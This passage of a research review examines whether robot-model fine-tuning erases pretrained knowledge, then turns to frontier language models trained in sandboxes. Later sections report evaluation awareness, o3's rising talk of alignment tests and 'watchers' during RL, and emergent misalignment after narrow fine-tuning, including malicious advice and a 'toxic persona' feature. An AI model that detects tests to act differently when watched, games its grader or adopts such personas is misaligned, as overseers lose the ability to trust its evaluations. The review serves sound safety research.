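PaliGemma is unlikely to know so little. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to describe emojis, its descriptions matched the right emoji out of three about 90% of the time. They had left out emojis that it labelled wrongly, which partly explains the high score, but a model that can describe emojis can presumably tell red from blue. PaliGemma probably couldn't handle the answer format in Act2Answer. The comparison between OpenVLA and Prismatic is sounder because Prismatic could clearly handle that format.

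### More training on top

Act2Answer also tested OpenVLA after further training on a small set of pick-and-place tasks, once with SFT and once with RL. Its average score fell from 53.3% to 47.2% after SFT and to 52.3% after RL. Its colour score fell from 89% to 82% after SFT and to 88% after RL, and its shape score fell from 64% to 53% after SFT and to 61% after RL.

This fits the pattern in language models, where RL usually disturbs other abilities less than SFT does. But OpenVLA was already guessing in the other ten categories, so losing more knowledge could hardly lower those scores. After SFT, it scored 37% on telling the time and 41% on emotion, far enough below 50% to suggest that it more often missed both pictures or misunderstood the command. Only colour and shape really test retention, and the team reports results for a single model.

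### Information that doesn't reach the robot's choice

The team trained linear probes on every layer to find out whether the robot models still contained the missing knowledge. Each probe predicted which picture was correct, regardless of which one the robot chose. The tests covered attributes, states, emotion and counting. The table gives the accuracy of the best layer in the backbone (inherited from the VLM) and in the part that produces actions, averaged over categories.

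| Model | Backbone | Action layers |
|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| OpenVLA | 68.7% | 64.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7% | 62.6% |
| π₀ | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| SmolVLA | 63.2% | 57.7% |

The probes did best in the middle layers and often fell close to chance near the output. To summarise the decline, the team calculated a retention ratio:

retention = (best accuracy in action layers − 50) / (best accuracy in backbone − 50)

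For π₀, this ratio is 5.4 / 15.0, or 0.36, so only about a third of the backbone's advantage over guessing remained in the action layers. For OpenVLA, it is 0.78. (The team reports 0.77, perhaps because it averaged the categories differently.) Yet OpenVLA's average success in these four categories was 49%. The answer could be partly recovered from the layers that produce OpenVLA's movements, but it didn't affect where the cube went.

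The evidence suggests that some of this knowledge is disconnected rather than erased, but three gaps weaken this evidence. First, the team probed only the robot models, not Prismatic, so the results don't show how much information was lost. A score of 90% on Prismatic would mean that most of it is gone, while 69% would mean that none is. Second, the team didn't probe celebrities, the category with the largest drop. Third, the probes could have learned part of the task themselves. After enough examples labelled by who is smiling more, a probe may detect smiles from basic visual features, even if the model no longer links the word "smiling" to those features.

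Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the figures. With at most 300 attempts in each category, some layer is likely to beat 50% by luck. Probes trained on shuffled labels would show how much of the result this explains.

### The same probe before and after

In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) made the missing comparison for depth, meaning how far away each part of a scene is. They probed for depth in a VLM, Molmo2-ER, and in MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a robot model built from it. The robot model's developers first taught the VLM to produce action tokens alongside general picture tasks, then added an action expert while keeping the VLM frozen, and finally trained everything on robot data alone.

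The score was the share of image points where the probe's depth estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of a reference. The robot model scored lower than the VLM at all 36 layers. The gap was smallest in the middle layers, at about four percentage points, and largest at the last layer, where the VLM scored 75.2% and the robot model 50.6%. Over the last few layers, depth became easier to read from the VLM and harder to read from the robot model.

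Hackett and colleagues then looked for the cause of that late decline. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to the model's running total. Deleting the feed-forward outputs of the last three layers raised the robot model's score from 50.6% to 58.4%, but raised the VLM's by only 1.5 points. The deletion recovered about a third of the final gap, so the robot model's last layers had evidently been obscuring information that was still present.

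The rest of the gap could be erasure, or the robot model could encode depth in a form that is harder for the probe to decode. The probe had 42 million parameters, though, so it could decode more than a simple linear code. The study covers one pair of models, a few hundred images and a single run of each deletion test. It measures agreement with another network's depth estimates, and representing depth differs from knowing a celebrity's face. Still, depth is clearly useful for controlling a robot arm, so training can weaken a representation even when it is relevant to the task.

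In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π₀ for 30,000 steps and tracked how accurately its activations in one middle layer could be matched to the right instruction, using tasks held out from the matching procedure. Accuracy started at 62.74%, dropped sharply early on, partly recovered and then declined again. Meanwhile, success on familiar tasks kept rising almost throughout.

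Success on altered versions of the tasks followed the matching score instead. Ranking the six trained checkpoints by either measure gave the same order, except that one pair of neighbours swapped places. Six points from one training run can't show that the weaker match caused the failures, but they are enough to show that good results on the training tasks can hide a decline elsewhere.

### Signs, arrows and weather symbols

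*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of OpenVLA and Prismatic, found a similar pattern. It introduced VL-Think, a set of eight tasks in which a robot places a carrot on the board that matches an instruction. The VLMs saw the same scenes and said in text whether the board was present and where it was.

| Task | Prismatic, in text | OpenVLA, with carrot |
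|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |
| Weather symbols | 62% | 32% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Odd or even numbers | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |

The robot models fully retained only their knowledge of colour. The team suggests that robot training preserves this knowledge because colour helps with control and appears in robot data, while knowledge of subjects missing from that data fades. This is plausible and fits the high colour scores in Act2Answer. But the VLMs could answer "left", "center" or "right", and if each scene had three boards, guessing would score about 33%. Several of OpenVLA's scores are below that, so some failures may have come from misplacing the carrot rather than misreading the signs.

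The two studies share a lead author and the same pair of models, and Act2Answer took three of its categories from VL-Think, so they don't count as independent confirmation. Independent checks are rare in this field. He and Xu (2026) graded claims from 185 papers for their survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* and found no independent replication that met their definition.

The VL-Think study also compared attention maps, which show the parts of an image a model draws on most. The maps were sharply focused on the named object in Qwen2.5-VL but diffuse in OpenVLA. OpenVLA wasn't built from Qwen2.5-VL, so robot training may not explain the difference.

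In a plot of activations for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife", the three words formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. This looks like a collapse of the representation, but such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances, and the team calls them illustrative.

A linear probe is a more reliable measure. Using OpenVLA's activations, it sorted photographs into 100 categories with 79.9% accuracy, and with 77.5% after further supervised fine-tuning. Guessing would score about 1%, so much visual information survived robot training. We can't tell how much was lost, because there is no score for Prismatic, the model OpenVLA was built from.

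### A score of almost zero

*TwinBrainVLA* reports the most extreme loss. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, a four-billion-parameter VLM, on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object appears in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. They conclude that standard fine-tuning effectively erases the VLM's general abilities.

But POPE questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score this far below 50% probably means that the model had stopped giving valid answers, as with the HaluEval score of 2.3% that Huan and colleagues found after SFT on mathematics. The paper doesn't explain how invalid answers were scored. The score may instead count only objects the model correctly reports as present, in which case answering "no" every time would also produce a zero.

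Robot training could easily make a model lose the ability to say "yes" while it still represents the object. If the model has an action expert, training adjusts the activations to suit the expert, whether or not they still produce sensible words. Robot models built from the same VLM completed 55.2% of a set of simulated tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel, so they can't have stopped processing images. The POPE result is strong evidence that the model could no longer answer questions in text, but very weak evidence about what it still represents.

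### Words that still move the robot

Some pretrained concepts remain connected to action. Each active neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed direction to the running total, and researchers can read that direction as a list of the tokens it makes more likely. Häon and colleagues sampled ten such directions from every layer of the VLM PaliGemma and the robot model π₀. They counted a direction as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Interpretable directions were about equally common in both models, and they estimate that training had changed fewer than 25% of these neurons to predict actions.

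To test whether concepts inside OpenVLA affected its behavior, researchers forced groups of its neurons to stay active while it worked in simulation. Neurons associated with "fast" made the robot's hand move 27.7% further on average than neurons associated with "slow". OpenVLA had learned only to imitate action tokens, without labels for which ones meant fast movement, so it must have linked the tokens to a concept it already had.

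This is good evidence of reuse, but only for a concept that robots need. Speed varies in almost every recording, while a celebrity's identity almost never affects what a robot should do. The token lists also describe the weights, not what happens when the model runs. A neuron can keep its association with a word even if a matching picture no longer activates it.

### Recognising emojis

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether a robot model can still use a kind of knowledge that robot data rarely contain. Their robot had to choose the emoji named in the instruction from three on a table. They scored movement and recognition separately, using

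overall success = success at the movement × success at recognition

In a test with a real arm, a robot model built from PaliGemma reached an emoji in all 30 attempts but chose the right one in only 11, when guessing would give about 10. It had learned the movement but could no longer use PaliGemma's knowledge of emojis to choose the right target.

This model had gone through 80,000 steps of general robot training on 913,000 recordings before the team fine-tuned it on the emoji task. In simulation, the team also skipped the general stage and fine-tuned PaliGemma with a small adapter. Recognition then exceeded 90% on emojis that weren't in the fine-tuning data. An adapter helped only slightly when the team fine-tuned the model that had gone through the general stage.

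Both models ended up producing motor commands, so the change of output can't explain the loss by itself. Most of the loss came with the long general training stage, which updated the whole network. However, skipping that stage made learning slower. The model fine-tuned directly from PaliGemma needed about 20,000 steps to learn a simple movement that the other model learned in 2,000 to 5,000.

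## What protecting or restoring robot models reveals about the cause

The losses in the previous section have several possible causes: the robot's small set of movements, the unfamiliar output format, the narrow training data and, in some designs, a new component whose weights start out random.

Developers have tried several ways to prevent or reverse the losses, and each attempt also tests what caused them. If a remedy helps the model keep more of its knowledge without changing the robot's movements, the narrow action space can't be what destroyed that knowledge.

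### The same movements written as text

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, a VLM with 12 billion parameters, on recordings of a robot arm, training only a small adapter. Their method, VLM2VLA, writes each movement as ordinary text. For example, [0.007, −0.002, −0.045, 1.0] means that the arm should move 7 millimetres forward, 2 to the right and 45 down with its gripper open.

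For comparison, they trained a second version that replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the ten tokens Gemma was least likely to write. The data and training were otherwise identical, so both versions could make the same movements. The table gives their average score on 11 tests of picture understanding and their success at picking up whatever lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in the robot data.

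| Model | Picture tests | Ash Ketchum task |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 | 63.9 | not tested |
| Movements in digits | 59.6 | 60% |
| Movements in rare tokens | 58.0 | 30% |

Both versions kept more than 90% of the original average, although every action consisted of just four numbers. A model can therefore keep most of its earlier knowledge when it is trained to produce only a few kinds of movement.

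The rare tokens barely affected the picture scores, but the robot succeeded half as often when it needed outside knowledge to choose an object. That difference is nine successes, with 30 attempts per version, so chance may account for some of it. On simple, familiar tasks, the two versions performed similarly. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the rare tokens left the model's knowledge poorly connected to its actions.

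They attribute most of the retention to the adapter, which is plausible, but they did not test a version with all the weights retrained. Both versions also learned to write a short plan in words before each movement, which may have helped them keep answering questions. The method is slow, with a median of 6.1 seconds per round of planning and movement, and it never rotates the gripper, so the results may not carry over to delicate work.

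The same picture tests also leave it unclear how much OpenVLA lost. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of twelve tests, including the English version of MMBench, but it scored 43.0 on the Chinese version, compared with 55.7 for its base model, Prismatic. It is very unlikely to have lost the knowledge needed for the English questions while keeping it for the Chinese ones. Many of the zeros, like the near-zero POPE score, probably reflect invalid answers.

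### Shielding the model from an untrained component

In ordinary training, the action expert in π₀ passes gradients, which are corrections to the network's weights, back into the VLM. The expert starts with random weights, so its first gradients may be unhelpful. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) tests the effect of blocking these gradients.

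With their method, knowledge insulation, the VLM learns to predict movements as tokens while also practising general tasks with pictures and text. Meanwhile the action expert trains on the recorded movements as usual. In simplified form, each attention layer of the expert computes

P₁ · sg(V₁) + P₂ · V₂

where V₁ is information from the VLM, V₂ is information from the expert itself, and P₁ and P₂ set how much of each to use. The stop-gradient operator, sg, changes nothing when the robot runs, but makes training treat V₁ as fixed. Suppose the expert's errors would shrink if one of the VLM's activations rose from 2 to 3. Ordinary training would adjust the VLM's weights to raise it. With the stop-gradient, only the expert's own weights adjust.

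In one test, a real robot arm had to put objects in a kitchen drawer and close it, after first opening the drawer, in a room that was not in its training data. Robots followed instructions less well when the expert's gradients reached the VLM. π₀-FAST, a version of π₀ that produces movements as tokens and has no expert, followed instructions well even though it was trained only on robot data. This suggests that the expert's gradients cause at least some of π₀'s trouble with language.

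Protecting the VLM did not make the robots less skilled. Insulated models and π₀ both succeeded about 94% of the time, averaged over four sets of simulated tasks. On real tabletop tasks with new objects and surroundings, the insulated model scored 55% of the available points and π₀ scored 49%, a difference within the margins of error. π₀ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well.

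The evidence about retention is indirect, because a robot can follow instructions without knowing much about the wider world. Driess and colleagues also made only ten attempts per task with each model. Gradients from an action expert can't fully explain the lost knowledge, since OpenVLA has no action expert and still showed large losses of knowledge.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a VLM that trained on robot data with one type of action component. In further training, it performed well with a new component of the same type but poorly with two other types. The paper suggests that the useful information was still there, but in a form the other components couldn't easily read. The paper's remedy is to train with all three types at once, so that the VLM can't specialise in one. This finding concerns information about movement, but a probe or a language output could have similar trouble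 reading other knowledge.

### Changing only the data

A robot model can forget even when its action space, output format and components all stay the same. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested this by training π₀ and another robot model, GR00T N1.5, on sets of ten simulated tasks, one after another, changing only the task and its recordings.

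In one set of tasks, training π₀ only on the current task's data reduced its success on earlier tasks by an average of 70 percentage points. There was no average drop when training also included stored examples from earlier tasks, about 20% of each task's data. Narrow data can evidently cause severe forgetting without any further restriction on the robot's actions.

Pretraining made the stored examples more effective at preserving earlier robot skills. With about 2% of the earlier data, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points, while small models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. These results cover only robot skills, so they don't show that the models kept their knowledge of celebrities or traffic signs.

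Mixing general data into robot training can help preserve a model's broader knowledge. Driess and colleagues found that pictures paired with text were particularly important when a robot had to pick up kinds of objects that its robot data didn't include. In several of their tests, this data also restored instruction following even though the expert's gradients could still reach the VLM. Since adding general data or blocking those gradients can each work alone, the harm may come from disruptive gradients that go uncorrected because nothing in the robot data rewards the older abilities.

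The type of general data seems to matter. *Beyond Data Scaling* reports that captions helped later robot performance more than other mixtures did, perhaps because a caption covers objects, their properties and their positions.

However, training on general data does not always protect a model. π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, was trained on such data, yet Hancock and colleagues measured a score of only 6.8 on the English version of MMBench. The form of its answers may again explain part of the low score, and it is unclear how much of its training would have had to be general data to prevent the rest.

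### Restoring knowledge by merging weights

*Bring Back Language to Actions* starts with a finished robot model and mixes its weights with those of PaliGemma, the VLM it came from. For each weight matrix, the method takes the change that robot training made and splits it into simple directions, as in the sums in earlier sections. It then chooses how much of each direction to keep:

W_merged = W_VLM + α₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + α₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

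Setting every α to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting every α to 1 gives the robot model. A short training run finds values in between that preserve both movements and language, without changing either model's weights. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday pictures, and average success on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

| Model | Picture questions | Robot tasks |
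|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 8.2 | 91.3% |
| π₀.₅, one α per layer | 38.2 | 4.3% |
| π₀.₅, one α per direction | 48.7 | 90.2% |
| π₀-FAST | 9.9 | 80.0% |
| π₀-FAST, every α set to 0.9 | 9.0 | 11.7% |
| π₀-FAST, one α per direction | 28.9 | 71.4% |

The merged version of π₀.₅ recovered most of the lost accuracy on picture questions and moved the robot almost as well as before. A network of this size can therefore hold both abilities, so limited capacity probably did not cause the loss in π₀.₅. Merging restored less accuracy in π₀-FAST and lowered its score on the robot tasks by about nine points, possibly because it produces language and movements through the same output.

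Uniform mixing that kept 90% of every change cut π₀-FAST's success from 80% to about 12% without improving its answers. Robot skill also depended on many directions of change. π₀.₅ never succeeded with only the 16 strongest directions in each matrix, and it needed about 1,000 to succeed more than 90% of the time. Language recovered with just 16, but this is less surprising because discarding the other directions returns most of the network to the original VLM.

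The merged model's knowledge could have come from PaliGemma's weights, so its success doesn't show that π₀.₅ still had that knowledge. π₀.₅'s own captions are better evidence. They were no longer coherent, but they still included fitting words such as "Kitchen pan", so π₀.₅ could apparently still recognise some of what was in the images.

### Skills that come back quickly

In the continual-learning study, the team looked for forgotten robot skills inside π₀ itself rather than restoring the original VLM's weights. They had trained the model with so few stored examples that it forgot heavily. First, they combined the VLM part from after training on the next task with the action expert from before it, and vice versa, and tested each combination on the earlier task.

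Both combinations did worse than the original pair but better than the fully updated model. Replacing the VLM part did more damage than replacing the expert, so changes in the VLM part caused more of the forgetting. The updated VLM part may still have held the information, though, because the original expert may be unable to use activations that the new training has rearranged.

The team then retrained the model on the earlier task, starting with the later VLM part. π₀ regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training time, depending on the set of tasks. A small model without pretraining needed 33% to 187%. A model could perform poorly while its skill was mostly intact, as in the counting experiments, where a small wrapper hid an old skill.

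However, the team retrained π₀ on the task's full set of recordings, so it may have learned some of the skill again. The later VLM part had also been trained on more tasks of this kind, so it might have learned any new one quickly. Comparing the time needed to relearn the task with the time needed to learn a similar but unfamiliar one would separate these explanations.

### Why freezing the whole model fails

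Driess and colleagues froze the VLM so that training couldn't damage it, and trained only the new parts. The robot scored 0%. They conclude that a VLM's existing representations don't contain enough of what a robot needs.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted several VLMs into robot models by adding the same small action component to each. They found a similar problem when they froze only the vision encoder, which turns images into visual tokens. The Calvin benchmark measures how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes on average, and the Simpler benchmark measures its success rate on four simulated tasks.

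| Model | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, vision frozen | Simpler, all trained | Simpler, vision frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.856 | 2.855 | 48.00% | 23.95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.057 | 2.823 | 46.75% | 25.50% |
| PaliGemma | 3.506 | 0.495 | 55.25% | 13.25% |

Freezing the vision encoder sharply reduced performance in every model. With its encoder frozen, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the fully trained three-billion-parameter model, even though it still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters. Freezing the word embeddings, which turn words into activations, made little difference.

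The robots in these tests saw simulated scenes, so the encoders might only have needed to adjust to artificial images. To check this, Zhang and colleagues first trained a different VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, to predict robot movements from real photographs. They then froze its vision encoder and trained the VLM as a robot model. Its success rate on Simpler was 45.7% if the encoder had been free to change during the first stage and 28.0% if it hadn't. Without the first stage, it was 27.6%.

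Artificial images therefore can't explain most of the problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that answering questions and controlling an arm need different visual features. A model can label a picture of a carrot without representing exactly where a gripper should close on it. But the photographs also showed robot arms and tabletops from the robot's usual viewpoint, so some of the benefit may have come from adapting to those scenes.

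Robot training therefore has to rebuild part of the model's perception, and the weights that change may also store older visual knowledge. Training could plausibly interfere with that knowledge even if the robot's limited set of movements does no damage by itself. These tests measured only how well the robot performed, so they don't show that rebuilding erases anything. Models that started with random weights performed very poorly on Calvin and Simpler, so the pretrained features are useful for control even though they need changes.

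Freezing part of a model can preserve its old features while the rest adapts to the robot. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues froze one of OpenVLA's two vision encoders and trained the other (*Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, 2025). Success on four simulated tasks rose from 35.0% to 55.6%.

Another option is to freeze parts of the model for only some of the training. *Beyond Data Scaling* froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers during broad robot training, then let all the weights change during training on the final tasks. This raised success from 78.9% to 82.6% on one benchmark and from 77.1% to 80.5% on another. These modest gains show that protecting parts of the model early is compatible with the later changes that control seems to require.

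### Separating the causes

In these experiments, models kept or regained most of their general abilities while making the same movements, so a narrow action space isn't enough to cause the large losses. The experiments can't rule out some effect, though, because none of them gave two otherwise identical robots different sets of movements.

The clearest evidence is that narrow data causes forgetting, at least for robot skills, because the continual-learning study changed only the data. Gradients from an untrained component probably add to the damage in models like π₀. The output format can explain why a model stops giving usable answers and why its knowledge no longer guides its movements, but there is less evidence that it erases that knowledge.

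The effects of data and format are hard to separate because each changes how much the other helps. Grover and colleagues also trained OpenVLA with movements written as text, with general picture-and-text data mixed in, and with both. Text movements alone raised success by 15 points, general data alone by 16, and the two together by 43. General data may be much more useful when the robot's movements are written in the same vocabulary. However, these figures measure robot success, so they don't show whether the model kept more of its earlier knowledge.

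The amount of retraining is another confounder. For the model that kept over 90% of its picture scores, training changed only an adapter and used a single collection of recordings, while OpenVLA had a different base model and trained on far more robot data. The emoji experiments in the previous section have the same problem. All of these robots also learned by imitation, so we can't tell from these results whether reinforcement learning with the same motor commands would do as much damage.

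## What frontier language models trained in sandboxes show

Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, combine very broad pretraining with RL in sandboxes. Unlike robot models, they keep reading and writing text throughout. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company sandboxes its models during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI considers training without an internet connection the responsible way to develop such models.

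Training in a sandbox restricts what these models can affect much more than what they can read about. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live one. A model can read a page about medicine or company law, but it can't change a real website or see how real people would respond.

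The restriction also ends before public release. OpenAI's staff first use a new model in their own work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. If the model kept its knowledge of workplaces but didn't use it in the sandbox, that knowledge could guide its actions once it has this access.

OpenAI adopted its offline rule in 2026. Most of the models in the studies below predate the rule, so their training may not have been closed in this strict sense. Kitson reports a similar step at Anthropic, but for internal evaluations rather than training.

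### What knowledge scores can show

The most obvious way to check whether RL changes a model's general knowledge is to give the model the same test just before and just after RL. A finished model's score isn't enough by itself, because it reflects pretraining and every later stage together. The MMLU score of Wei and colleagues' Llama model stayed steady, which is reassuring, but this is only a rough guide to frontier models, which may go through much longer and more varied RL.

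Even if a model's score stayed the same, much of its world model would remain untested. For example, the model could answer exam questions about law as well as before but become worse at predicting how a colleague would react to a deleted file.

To isolate the effect of closed environments, a laboratory would have to train two copies of the same base model, one in closed environments and one in open ones, and compare them. None of the work discussed here does this. The observations from frontier models can suggest whether knowledge of the outside world survives training in closed environments, but they can't show what difference the closed environments made.

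### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. To do this, a model must represent something that differs between the two, so this ability is evidence that it represents more of the world than its current task.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. An answer v counts as 1 if it points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. With K questions, the transcript's score is

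P(eval) = (v₁ + … + v_K) / K

If four of five answers point to a test, the score is 0.8. The team then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Newer models scored higher within each family of closed models. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google, and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic. Anthropic's lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and its highest from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, so size may explain some of the difference.

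Some of this success could come from superficial cues. The test transcripts included many short questions and answers, while the real ones were more often coding sessions, so a model could do fairly well from the type of task alone. Writing style also mattered. In a separate comparison of real conversations, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

But GPT-5.4's answers suggest that it was responding to more than style. On two sets of realistic work tasks, it almost never answered that the purpose was to measure a model's performance. Yet when asked where the same transcripts came from, it identified them as tests more than 89% of the time. It could apparently treat a task as practical work and still recognise its origin. The difference might also come from the wording of the questions, which affected several models' scores.

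Asking a model whether it is being tested can make it consider the possibility when it otherwise wouldn't, and the model may not answer honestly. Examining its activations avoids both problems. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could distinguish tests from real use based on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour by strengthening or removing activation directions related to this awareness. Those experiments are the best evidence that models use the distinction as well as represent it.

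### More talk of tests as training went on

These results don't show whether evaluation awareness comes from pretraining or from RL. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the company's o3 model through a stage of RL that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They read the reasoning that o3 wrote before acting in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

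During this stage, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training had included no such environments. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so o3 had not simply started calling every test an alignment evaluation.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, or reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of a task. For example, a model playing an office worker is metagaming if it reasons about how someone will grade its answer. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test. In one environment it rose steadily while reasoning length hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase there.

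A sandbox separates a model from the outside world, but the model's reward still depends on a scoring process outside the task's scenario. Thinking about that process can help the model score well, so RL may encourage it. On this subject at least, training seems to have led the model to draw more on its ideas about the outside world. If training had narrowed its world model, we would expect it to draw on them less.

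However, the study measured only what o3 wrote, and the model's underlying representation may not have changed. Pretraining text contains plenty about exams and AI testing, so RL may only have made o3 more likely to mention ideas it already had, much as it made existing features more active in smaller models. A sceptical reply on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, disputes whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

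The models were also often wrong about their situation. GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. No confirmed case showed the model recognising that it was in real use, so the observations are better evidence of how models represent tests than of how well they understand their actual situation.

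Rates of test awareness in other models have both risen and fallen. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the technical report published with the model), which shows expressed awareness of tests rising from 20% to 80% over training. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, found awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

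A model that mentions tests less often may be noticing fewer of them, or it may have stopped writing about them. After further training, o3's metagaming in one environment fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which explained the drop. Models that answer without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. The rate at which a model mentions tests is therefore a lower limit on how often it recognises them.

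### From insecure code to bad advice

Other experiments show that training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves far beyond that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

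In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the result at OpenAI and found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect.

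Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini by RL, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment again spread beyond the training subject, and it was stronger in a version of the model that had received no safety training. They argue that the reward, a single number per answer, carries too little information to describe a whole malicious character, so RL may be drawing on a representation the model already has. The argument is plausible, but it leaves out what the model can learn from its own attempts during RL.

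### Characters learned in pretraining

To look for such a representation, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, using text from its pretraining data. They compared the strength of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then took the 1,000 that had increased most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. Ten features had a particularly strong effect on misalignment.

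The most influential of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

These results suggest that narrow training acts on existing broad representations. A model trained on many novels and arguments can represent a character who gives harmful advice. Training on insecure code strengthens that representation because it makes the code in the examples more likely. The same character also has views about money, power and other people, which the model expresses when someone asks about those subjects.

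A model can change internally before its behaviour visibly changes. When only 5% of the training examples were bad and the rest were good, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, while misalignment scores were still zero.

The original behaviour also returned quickly. After 35 steps of training on secure code, misalignment had almost disappeared, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So few steps of training on health advice are very unlikely to have taught the model good conduct from scratch. Its earlier behaviour was probably suppressed, much as the ability to count a's survived behind a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

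### Existing characters or new associations

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning creates new associations. The autoencoder used to find the persona features was trained on pretraining text, so it was much better suited to finding existing features than new ones. Wang and colleagues note that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders. Still, strengthening the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o before any of the harmful fine-tuning caused malicious answers, so at least that feature already existed and could affect what the model said.

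However, the connection between the assistant and this character may be new. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared features before and after fine-tuning in four open models. Features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm strengthened, while those for safety and the model's identity as an assistant weakened. But fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

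If misalignment required only stronger representations of bad characters, the documents should arguably have caused it too. The question-and-answer format may matter because it puts the harmful words in the assistant's replies, which teaches the model that the assistant is a bad character. If so, training creates a new association between the model's existing representations of the assistant and of bad characters. Artificial text may also be more consistent than human writing, which would make it easier to learn from.

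The study of o3 contains another hint of new associations. As RL went on, o3 increasingly used the words "scoreboard" and "watchers" for feedback and oversight that were not part of a task's story. The words and the idea of being watched must have come from pretraining, but o3 seems to have learned to connect them during RL.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow training can also damage a model's ability to represent different characters. In its experiments, models answered questionnaires while playing various characters. A model fine-tuned on insecure code had fewer effective directions (roughly, independent ways its activity varied) than the original model or one fine-tuned on secure code. The comparison with secure code makes it unlikely that training on code alone caused the loss.

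Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing that training narrowed what a model represents. But the difference was greatest in the final layers, near the output, so the model may have become worse at expressing different characters while still representing them in earlier layers. The result doesn't establish that the model lost knowledge about people.

### When training rewards cheating

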